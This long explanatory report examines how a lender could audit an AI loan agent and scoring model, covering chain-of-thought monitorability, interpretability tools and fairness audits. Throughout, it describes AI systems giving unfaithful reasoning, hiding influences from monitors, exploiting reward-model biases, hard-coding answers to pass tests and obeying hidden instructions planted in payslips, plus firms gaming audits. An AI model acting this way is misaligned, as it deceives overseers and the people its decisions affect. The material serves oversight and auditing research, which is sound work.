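METR warns that simple influences may not appear in a model's written reasoning, such as when a model takes a protected characteristic into account while reviewing a résumé. A postcode that makes the agent more likely to choose a manual check is another simple influence. METR's result is therefore a reason to trust the agent's written sum of twelve months of deposits, but not its stated reason for the manual check.

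### What monitorability measures

Monitorability is how well a reader, usually another model, can work out from the available text how a model behaved. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) divide it into legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored high on both when given difficult tasks. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, add that their measure can't replace tests with models that try to evade detection.

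OpenAI published a set of monitorability tests in December 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three types:

- **Intervention.** The testers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process.** The model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor identifies the steps it took.
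- **Outcome.** The monitor predicts a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model's code cheats on its test.

The score combines two rates:

score = (share of real cases caught) × (share of harmless cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 95 per cent scores 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86, while one that flags everything scores zero. In these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning generally gave higher scores.

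A model's written reasoning can be highly monitorable even when part of it is false. METR gives the example of a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then ask what 16 plus 7 is. The dream is made up, but a reader can still see how the model got 23.

The same could happen at the lender if hidden text in a payslip told the agent to record 3,100 euros and the agent wrote, "The corrected salary is 3,100 euros." That account would be false because nobody corrected the salary, but a monitor that compared it with the visible payslip would still raise an alarm. The lender could use the sentence to catch the manipulation, but couldn't give it to an applicant or a court as the reason for its decision.

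### How the evidence weakens

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can read the reasoning and penalises any mention of a postcode, the model can improve its score by leaving postcodes out of its written reasoning while still using them. OpenAI therefore aims to hide the reasoning from its automated graders.

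*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, explains that graders accidentally had access to the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI became less concerned about these incidents after investigating them, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure from graders that see the reasoning would make the reasoning less informative.

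Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to make it reliable evidence. According to Young, Anthropic found that models that learned during training to exploit hints for a higher reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

The lender may also never see the model's original reasoning. According to OpenAI's 2024 *o1 system card*, ChatGPT displayed a summary of the model's reasoning. A summary makes the model harder to copy, but it can omit the sentence an auditor needs. Young searched for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Keyword searches are crude, and final answers are not summaries, but a lender that keeps only the agent's answer would probably lose most of the acknowledgements.

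A model can also do more of its reasoning without words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that observers can see less of a model's reasoning when it reasons in lists of numbers instead of text. OpenAI moved partly in this direction with GPT-6 Astra, which uses looped Transformers. These pass the text through the same layers several times before writing the next token. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

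### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline occurred because Astra more often wrote little or no reasoning before answering, which left the monitor less text to read. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared texts of similar length.

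When testers added a patient's opinion to health questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning presented what looked like an independent medical argument. The same kind of failure would mislead a lender. An agent influenced by a postcode could write two true sentences about a payslip, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with either.

Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with its predecessor, though monitors that saw everything generally did worse. In the same health test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did.

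OpenAI also measured how well models can control their reasoning on request, for example by writing it entirely in lowercase. Among texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can control its reasoning on request might also change it to avoid detection by a monitor. Astra sometimes succeeded when testers instructed it to avoid detection, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text.

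That last finding fits METR's, but the protection shrinks as models need less written reasoning. Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra controls its reasoning so much better. It is fairly confident that graders didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that the new architecture isn't the cause.

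OpenAI released the model anyway because its other tests indicated that Astra respects security and safety restrictions better than its predecessor. It also concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought, and is investigating monitors that read a model's activations instead of its text. OpenAI has published data and code for its monitorability tests, so the lender can ask any supplier for comparable results.

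### A test with 500 paired files

The lender can test its own agent's stated reasons without access to the weights. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest template for such a test. It tested seven language models on pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application, calling the debt burden an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, writing that good creditworthiness outweighed the same burden. It never gave religion as a reason.

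Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its written reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

To test whether postcodes influence the agent, the lender takes 500 past files and makes two versions of each, one with a postcode from a poorer district and one with a postcode from a wealthier district of the same town. Everything else stays the same. The lender has to change the postcode in every document, because a mismatch between the application form and the bank statement would give the agent a good reason to ask for a manual check.

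Suppose the agent makes these choices:

| Agent's choice | Files |
|---|---|
| Manual check only with the poorer postcode | 31 |
| Manual check only with the wealthier postcode | 9 |
| Same choice with both postcodes | 460 |

The choice changed in 40 files, but some of these changes may be due to chance. To estimate how many, the lender runs one version of every file a second time, unaltered. Suppose 18 choices change. Random changes should go in both directions about equally, so chance would explain roughly nine in each. The other 22 of the 40 changes, or 4.4 per cent of all the files, are probably due to the postcode.

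McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used, calculates how often chance alone would produce such an imbalance. If the postcode had no effect, each of the 40 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 31 to 9 would occur about 0.07 per cent of the time.

Next, someone reads the reasoning for both versions of the 40 files, which makes 80 texts. Repeating the address doesn't count as giving it as a reason. If the agent cites the postcode in five of the 40 pairs, the rate is 12.5 per cent. This is slightly unfair to the agent because it includes files where the choice changed by chance, and the agent had no reason to cite the postcode in those. But even if all five are among the 22 changes that the postcode probably caused, the agent left out the deciding factor in the other 17.

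The reader should count denials separately from other mentions. Arcuschin and colleagues count a remark that an attribute is "not a factor" as a mention, because they are looking for influences that never come up. But if the postcode changed the outcome, a denial is worse for the lender than silence, because a loan officer may believe it. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models' did, sometimes describing them as irrelevant to the loan.

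A test of this size can miss small effects. With 18 random changes, the difference between the two directions varies by about √18, or 4.2 files, so a difference of fewer than eight files (1.6 per cent of the 500) could easily be chance. Arcuschin and colleagues found several preferences in loan decisions of only about 2 percentage points. If the lender also tests ages, names and employers, it needs a stricter threshold for each, because running more tests produces more false positives, as in the dead-salmon experiment.

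The lender should also confirm that its method can find a hidden reason. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain attributes without mentioning them, and their software detected 85 per cent of these planted preferences. The lender could give a copy of its agent a similar instruction about one postcode and repeat the test.

If the postcode does influence the agent, the lender can have a program remove addresses before the agent reads the documents, then repeat the test with other clues to the district, such as the name of a local employer. Asking the agent for a fuller explanation is unlikely to help.

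The lender can test the agent's stated reason for checking application 5120 in the same way. It makes a copy with a current payslip and a consistent spelling of the employer's name, then runs both versions through the agent several times. If the agent regularly sends the corrected copy straight to scoring and the original to a loan officer, the lender can record the two discrepancies as the reason, along with these results. If the corrected copy also goes to a loan officer, something else in the file is enough to trigger the check, and the agent's text belongs in the log only as a record of what it wrote.

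## Inspecting a model's internal computation

Rerunning the agent on paired files can show that a postcode changes its choice, but not how. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out by reading a network's activations and working out which computation they belong to. They need the network's weights, so suppose the lender has switched from its rented agent to an openly available model.

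### What a probe can detect

The simplest tool is a probe, the kind of small classifier that developers also use to block misuse. The lender could run a thousand files through the agent, label each one by whether its postcode is in a poor district, and train a probe to predict the label from the activations. If the probe correctly labels 95 per cent of new files, the activations contain information about the district.

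The agent may still not use that information. Its activations probably also reflect the bank's name and the length of the statement, and most such details have no effect on the choice. The probe may also have learned to detect something that is only correlated with the postcode, such as the names of local employers. Because the lender has to pick the concept in advance, a probe can't reveal an influence that nobody suspected.

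### Splitting activations into features

Reading single neurons doesn't help much either, because many respond to several unrelated things. They probably do so because a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0 |
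| Debt | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Address | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, but when only one is present, the pair of numbers identifies it. If all three are present, the numbers cancel to zero, so the scheme works only when few concepts are active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder relies on this. It is a small network that converts the activations x into a long list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

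f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training looks for the W, D, b and c that minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, the sum penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. (Developers also limit the size of D, since otherwise the network could shrink every feature to avoid the penalty.)

Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. These labels can be wrong even for simple arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

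### From features to an attribution graph

Features show what a network represents at one point, but not how one feature leads to the next. Each feature of a sparse autoencoder usually combines a very large number of neurons, so tracing it back through a layer soon involves most of that layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda therefore explored transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input using sparse intermediate features.

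Ameisen and colleagues built their method on a version whose features can contribute to every later layer. It works as follows.

1. Train the transcoder and put it in place of the layers it imitates. The result is a replacement model. The original's attention layers, which move information from one part of the text to another, stay in place.
2. Run one prompt through both models. Fix the attention patterns at the original's values, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output is off. The copy now gives exactly the original's output on this prompt.
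3. Calculate how much each feature adds to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection. These contributions form the attribution graph.
4. Remove the features that contribute little. This typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent.
5. Group the remaining features by meaning, by hand.

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Without them, the replacement only roughly matches the original model. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases, excluding easy tokens that the original predicted with over 80 per cent confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, the transcoder had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

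### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It might have memorised this pairing, or it might have worked out the state and then its capital.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that push the model towards naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then both strengthen features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

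The graph describes the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues had to test it on the original model. They suppressed groups of features by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its usual value, and recorded what the model wrote. For one test, they also took the California features from a version of the prompt that replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland".

| Change to the original model | What it wrote |
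|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Sacramento |

This is better evidence than a correlation. The Texas features might have been active only because the prompt mentions a Texan city, while the answer came entirely from the memorised pairing. In that case, replacing the Texas features with California ones would not have changed the answer from "Austin". The lender uses the same reasoning when it reruns an application with lower debts.

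Interventions can mislead too. They often push activations outside their normal range. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect. Some agreement with the graph is guaranteed, because the procedure holds earlier layers at values that match it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

The researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature in a pair and compared the effect on the other with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. When they made the same change in the copy and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but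 became less similar over further layers.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the computation behind a piece of written reasoning. They asked the model for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, and told it the answer a person had reached by hand. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate figure that would fit. When they changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match. But they had a clear guess about what they would find, and the graph didn't explain why the model used the suggestion at all.

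### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor usually has no such guess. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a secret objective and tested whether auditors could find it. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing these biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents, for example by ending a poem with a rhyme about the poem itself.

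Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three had the weights and the training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and manipulative prompts. The team that could only query the model failed. This suggests that access matters. But there were only four teams, and the successful ones had the data as well as the weights, so the result can't show how much examining the model's internal computation contributed.

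Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model, knowing its objective. They found a feature for the scorers' biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When the same text was not formatted as a chat, the feature was active in one case out of 100. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48 to 12 per cent. But most of the push towards "chocolate" came through connections that bypassed these features. Training had apparently also taught the model this habit directly, so an auditor looking only for the secret objective could overlook it.

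### Internal tools against plain questioning

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a language model so they could repeat the test many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could then make up to ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

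| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Internal steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside a conversation. Sampling user messages means having the model write the user's side of a conversation. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer. "Automated" means that another language model produced many varied inputs. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, these tools did no better than ordinary chat.

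The internal tools did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 per cent with plain questioning to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Even at their best, the tools did worse than the automated questioning.

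Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, with one clear exception. On a model biased against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 15 with automated text completion. The autoencoder's features had pointed the investigator towards AI policy. In another case, the features pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator never worked out that the model was writing fixed answers to pass particular tests.

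The benchmark measures the tool and the investigator together, so a better investigator might learn more from the same features. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. The results don't show that outside access is always enough, and the researchers cite an earlier exercise in which auditors without internal access couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed. A customer of a rented model may not be able to use the tools that performed best, because the developer can limit customers to ordinary conversations.

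### Several circuits for one behaviour

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and it made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. But the two tools may have different uses. Lindsey and colleagues accept that a simpler tool such as a probe may be enough once someone has a hypothesis, but they expect finding the hypothesis to often be the hardest part. The AI regulation case supports this view, though it is only one of 14 behaviours.

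More fundamentally, a behaviour may not have a single correct circuit. Suppose the agent chooses a manual check whenever its "poor district" feature or its "unknown employer" feature is active, and the two always occur together in the test files. A circuit with either feature alone reproduces every choice. Switching off just one feature changes nothing, so a careless researcher might conclude that neither matters. The researcher has to switch off both to discover the rule. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues searched networks small enough to check every candidate circuit, and found many different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour.

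The circuit found also depends on which copy of the model is used. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model an abbreviated form of the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. Their cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features keep strengthening each other. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph misrepresents its mechanism even though it produces the right answer.

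Other parts of the computation are missing from the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three years to choose from. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the letter B and the text after it, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. That step depends on attention, which the method does not explain. The lender's agent also picks from a short list when it chooses between scoring and a manual check, so its graph could leave out the same step. In another case, the graph for a malware request written in scrambled spelling contained almost nothing but error nodes, and hidden text in a payslip could be scrambled too.

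Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method is quite likely to miss a computation that matters for safety, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Words the model hasn't written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take a different approach, which requires no trained copy. Their Jacobian lens translates activations into words that the model is disposed to write, now or later, even if it never does. For each layer ℓ they calculate

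J = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

Here h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text. The derivative measures how a small change in them would alter the last layer's activations at the same or a later position t′, and E is the average over positions in a thousand prompts. Researchers multiply new activations by J, apply the model's usual final step to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and read the highest-scoring tokens.

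To test these representations, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model that had read a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it continued writing in Spanish. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". It also showed that a model had represented suspicious search results as a prompt injection. This could help the lender, whose agent might obey a hidden instruction without mentioning it. The lender would first have to measure how often ordinary bank statements produce the same words.

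*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. It also reports that the representations the lens reads account for less than 10 per cent of the variance in any layer. Anthropic says they aren't involved in most of what a model does, such as recalling simple facts. In the Spanish experiment, something other than the word the lens could read kept the model writing in Spanish. A postcode could likewise influence the agent without an auditor being able to see it through the lens. The lens also works only for concepts that fit in a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions.

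### Evidence about application 5120

None of these tools would help much in a dispute over the refusal itself, which came from the scoring model. They could matter if the applicant claimed that the agent had ordered the manual check because of the postcode.

If the model is open, an expert could draw the graph using the library that Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained person usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, though follow-up tests can take longer. This much work is feasible for one disputed file but not for 50,000.

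Suppose the graph contains a "poor district" feature that pushes towards the manual check. The expert suppresses it, and the agent sends the file straight to scoring in 18 of 20 runs. Suppressing unrelated features equally strongly has that effect in only 2 of 20. The expert then restores the features and changes the postcode throughout the file, and the agent again usually chooses scoring. These results together would be good evidence that the postcode contributed to this choice. The postcode test is more persuasive than the internal one because the other side can repeat it and it doesn't depend on anyone's label for a feature. The internal test suggests that the postcode mattered because the agent responded to the district's poverty and not, say, to an address it couldn't match.

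If the postcode did not appear in the graph, that would not prove that the lender's model ignored it. The postcode could still influence the decision through attention, an error node or a second circuit that nobody found. The lender also could not send the applicant the graph as an explanation, because even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A one-sentence summary would be readable, but an expert would have chosen what to leave out, and the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied".

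If the lender went back to its rented agent, only the developer could run the internal tests. The applicant would have to trust a report from a company with an interest in the result, unless an independent examiner also got access to the weights.

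## Auditing decisions by behaviour, records and access

An auditor who has neither the weights nor a trustworthy explanation can still examine the decisions. The lender should have a record of each person it accepted or refused. The auditor can compare outcomes between groups, submit test applications, rerun past decisions and check which model made them.

### Approval rates by group

Suppose an auditor draws 200 applicants from a minority group and 200 others at random from last year's files. The lender accepted 45 per cent of the minority group and 60 per cent of the others. The disparate impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one:

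0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

By convention, a ratio below 0.8 (four-fifths) is a warning sign. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) traces this threshold to US guidance on hiring, so it is not a legal limit for loans.

Chance could also have produced the gap. Its standard error is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.049

The gap of 0.15 is about three standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. With only 50 applicants per group, the same gap is about one and a half standard errors, which chance would produce about 13 per cent of the time. The ratio is 0.75 in both cases, so the auditor should report the sample size with it.

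The ratio also depends on how many people the lender accepts overall. If it accepted 96 per cent of one group and 99 per cent of the other, the ratio would be 0.97, close to parity, even though the lender would refuse the first group four times as often as the second.

To look for the cause of a gap in approval rates between groups, the auditor can compare applicants with similar incomes and debts. If the gap shrinks from 15 points to 4, most of it comes from those two inputs. The decisions may still be illegal. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that a hiring process can be illegal because of its unequal effects, even if it never uses the protected attribute.

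The auditor also has to know who belongs to which group. If the lender never recorded ethnicity, the auditor can ask a sample of applicants or, less reliably, guess from names and addresses.

### Pairs that differ in one attribute

The paired test that the lender ran on its agent also works on the scoring model, where it needs no statistics because the model always produces the same output for the same input. A single pair with different decisions therefore proves that the attribute mattered for that applicant. If the auditor changes the postcode on 1,000 past applications to one in a wealthier district and 60 refusals become acceptances, the postcode was decisive in 6 per cent of the files.

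This test misses indirect effects. If people in the minority group have lower incomes, the scoring model may refuse them more often without using the postcode, and only the approval rates will show it. Testing the scoring model alone also misses anything the agent does beforehand, such as misreading one employer's payslips.

To cover the whole process, the auditor would have to submit pairs of complete applications through the website. A false loan application may be illegal, so the auditor probably needs permission from the lender or a regulator, and asking can warn the lender that a test is coming.

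### Replaying the log

To replay a decision, the auditor needs the thirty inputs, the model version, the threshold, the score and the outcome. The auditor picks 500 logged decisions and reruns each one on the version of the scoring model in use at the time. If all 500 scores match the log, probably fewer than 0.6 per cent of all logged decisions (three divided by 500) would fail to match. A mismatch may mean someone altered the record or used a different version.

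The agent's answers vary, so an exact replay is impossible. The auditor can instead compare the figures the agent recorded with the stored documents. For application 5120, the auditor would find that the agent had counted a repaid loan as open.

A replay covers only the records that the lender kept. Suppose the lender deleted 500 of its 20,000 refusals. If an auditor gets 100 refusal letters directly from randomly chosen applicants and looks for each in the log, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will be missing (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰). The lender can make later tampering visible by including in each log entry a hash of the previous one and sending the newest hash to the auditor every day. If anyone then changes an old entry, the log will no longer match the auditor's hashes. The hashes can't show that an entry was true when the lender wrote it.

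The auditor can use the same letters to check that the lender is using the model under audit. The auditor runs each applicant's data through the audited model and compares the result with the letter. If the lender uses another model that decides 5 per cent of cases differently, checking 59 decisions chosen at random from all acceptances and refusals gives the auditor a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one discrepancy. Comparing hashes of the model files is quicker, but the lender could show the auditor one file and run another.

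A system may also change during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

### Choosing a flattering sample

A lender that selects the audit sample can improve its ratio without changing any decision. To raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.80, it has to show that it accepted 48 per cent of the minority group instead of 45 per cent. In a sample of 200 minority applicants, that means replacing six refused applicants with six accepted ones. A random sample of that size would often be three points off anyway, since the standard error of the approval rate is 3.5 points.

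Lafargue and colleagues studied how far a firm could take this. In their scenario, the firm gives the auditor a sample, and a supervisory authority with access to all the data can check whether the sample is representative. They simulated a firm that knew the authority's seven statistical tests and could keep drawing samples until one passed them all. These are the results for five of their seven datasets.

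| What the model predicts | True ratio | Best ratio undetected, 10% sample | Best ratio undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The tests worked well when the true ratio was far below 0.8, because the firm had to distort the data heavily. The exception was the bank account fraud data, where only about 1 per cent of records have a positive outcome, so the firm could change the ratio by altering very few of them. The lender's ratio of 0.75 is close to 0.8, which makes cheating harder to detect.

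The tests usually caught samples in which the firm had altered people's characteristics. They were less effective when the firm resampled real records or replaced some with other real ones. A sample built to look right by one measure of distance often failed a test based on another, so Lafargue and colleagues recommend combining tests. They also recommend using large samples and not letting the firm choose them. An auditor who sees only the sample can't run these tests.

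### Behaving differently during a test

A firm can also leave its data unchanged and answer the auditor's queries differently from real ones. Volkswagen did this with cars that detected emissions tests and temporarily ran cleaner. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report on Meta. The company monitored the keywords Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators saw fewer scams, but Meta had not introduced systematic screening.

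Very few false answers are enough. If d is the true gap between the groups' approval rates, ε the gap the auditor tolerates and n the size of the smaller group, Godinot and colleagues show that the firm has to change at least

m = (d − ε) × n

answers, rounded up. With 200 queries per group, two false answers hide one percentage point. The lender could reduce its gap from 15 points to 12, and so reach a ratio of 0.80, with six.

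An auditor can catch this by including applications whose real outcomes are already known, for example from applicants' letters. If k of the 400 queries are of this kind and the lender falsifies m answers at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − m/400)ᵏ

For six false answers, this is 26 per cent with 20 known cases and 78 per cent with 100. The check fails if the lender recognises the known cases and answers them truthfully.

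Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding the audit questions. The lender has to answer, say, 4,000 applications and commit to its answers before the auditor retrieves 400 of them. Encryption prevents the lender from learning which 400 the auditor chose. To get the same six false answers into those 400, on average, the lender now has to falsify about 60, which gives the auditor more chances to catch it. They say this takes little extra computation and requires no change to the model. However, the lender could build a fairer model just for the audit and use it for all 4,000 answers, which only a comparison with real decisions would expose.

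### What the auditor knows in advance

Another defence is to check whether the answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the auditor an independent dataset with correct answers, such as loans from elsewhere labelled by whether the borrowers repaid them. A firm that falsifies answers to look fair will usually make more mistakes on this dataset, and the auditor flags the firm if its mistakes exceed a threshold.

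The auditor's dataset has to stay secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a firm that knows exactly which answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, if such answers exist. An auditor who relies on a well-known public dataset is therefore easy to fool.

Secrecy solves only part of the problem. In experiments with US census data and photographs of celebrities, firms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. They did this best by applying ordinary techniques for making models fairer only to the answers they gave the auditor. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a firm could hide fell to zero for a model that recognised whether a person was smiling. In the other three set-ups, firms could still hide some of the gap.

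Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict threshold. Loan defaults are much harder to predict. Suppose honest models get 15 to 20 per cent of cases wrong, so the auditor tolerates 20 per cent. A lender whose model gets 15 per cent wrong can then falsify another 20 answers out of 400. With 200 applicants in each group, this hides 10 percentage points of the gap between the groups.

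These experiments assume that the firm recognises every audit query and sees them all before answering any, which is the worst case for the auditor. Auditors can make cheating harder by sending queries one at a time among ordinary traffic. The auditor might also be dishonest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers audits by several parties together, and warns that a firm could distort the combined result by colluding with one auditor.

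### From letters to training records

More access lets an auditor answer more questions, but every level leaves something open.

| The auditor has | What this can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from applicants | What the lender decided in those cases | Whether the cases are typical |
| Queries to the model | How the answer changes with one input | Whether real applicants get the same answers |
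| Logs and application files | Approval rates, and whether decisions can be replayed | Decisions that the lender left out |
| Weights | The exact rule for any input, tested in private | Why training produced that rule |
| Training data and records | Whether biased or poisoned loans shaped the rule | Records that the lender deleted earlier |

Lafargue and colleagues cite researchers who argue that auditors need at least to be able to query the model, and that access to weights is often unrealistic. For a small scoring model, the weights are worth asking for, because an auditor with a private copy can run a million test applications without the lender seeing them and adjusting its answers. The auditor still has to check that the copy matches the model in use.

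For the rented agent, the lender can offer only logs and queries.

### What explanations give away

Access for auditors and detailed explanations for applicants both create security risks. Suppose the scoring model is a weighted sum, and every letter lists the SHAP contribution of each input. For such a model, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

A fraud ring can submit two applications that differ in every input and subtract one list from the other:

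wᵢ = (φᵢ − φᵢ′) / (xᵢ − xᵢ′)

Two letters are then enough to work out all thirty weights, whereas it would take at least 310 applications if the letters gave only the decision. Counterfactual explanations reveal less, but each gives a point close to the border between refusal and acceptance. If the model is a weighted sum of thirty inputs, thirty points are enough to reconstruct the border, provided they lie exactly on it and are suitably varied. A model made of hundreds of trees takes more queries to copy, though detailed explanations still make copying it faster.

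Explanations can also expose past customers. A letter that describes the most similar borrower who defaulted might let the applicant identify that person. Exact scores can help an attacker work out whether someone's record was in the training data, because models often fit their training records better than new ones. Even approval rates can expose people in small groups. If the lender publishes that it refused all three applicants from one village, their neighbours may know who they are.

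The lender can reduce these risks by keeping such detail out of applicants' letters and giving it only to the auditor. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, gets the full list of contributions and the logs, and can run queries. If the auditor finds a discrepancy, a regulator or court can ask for the weights and training data.

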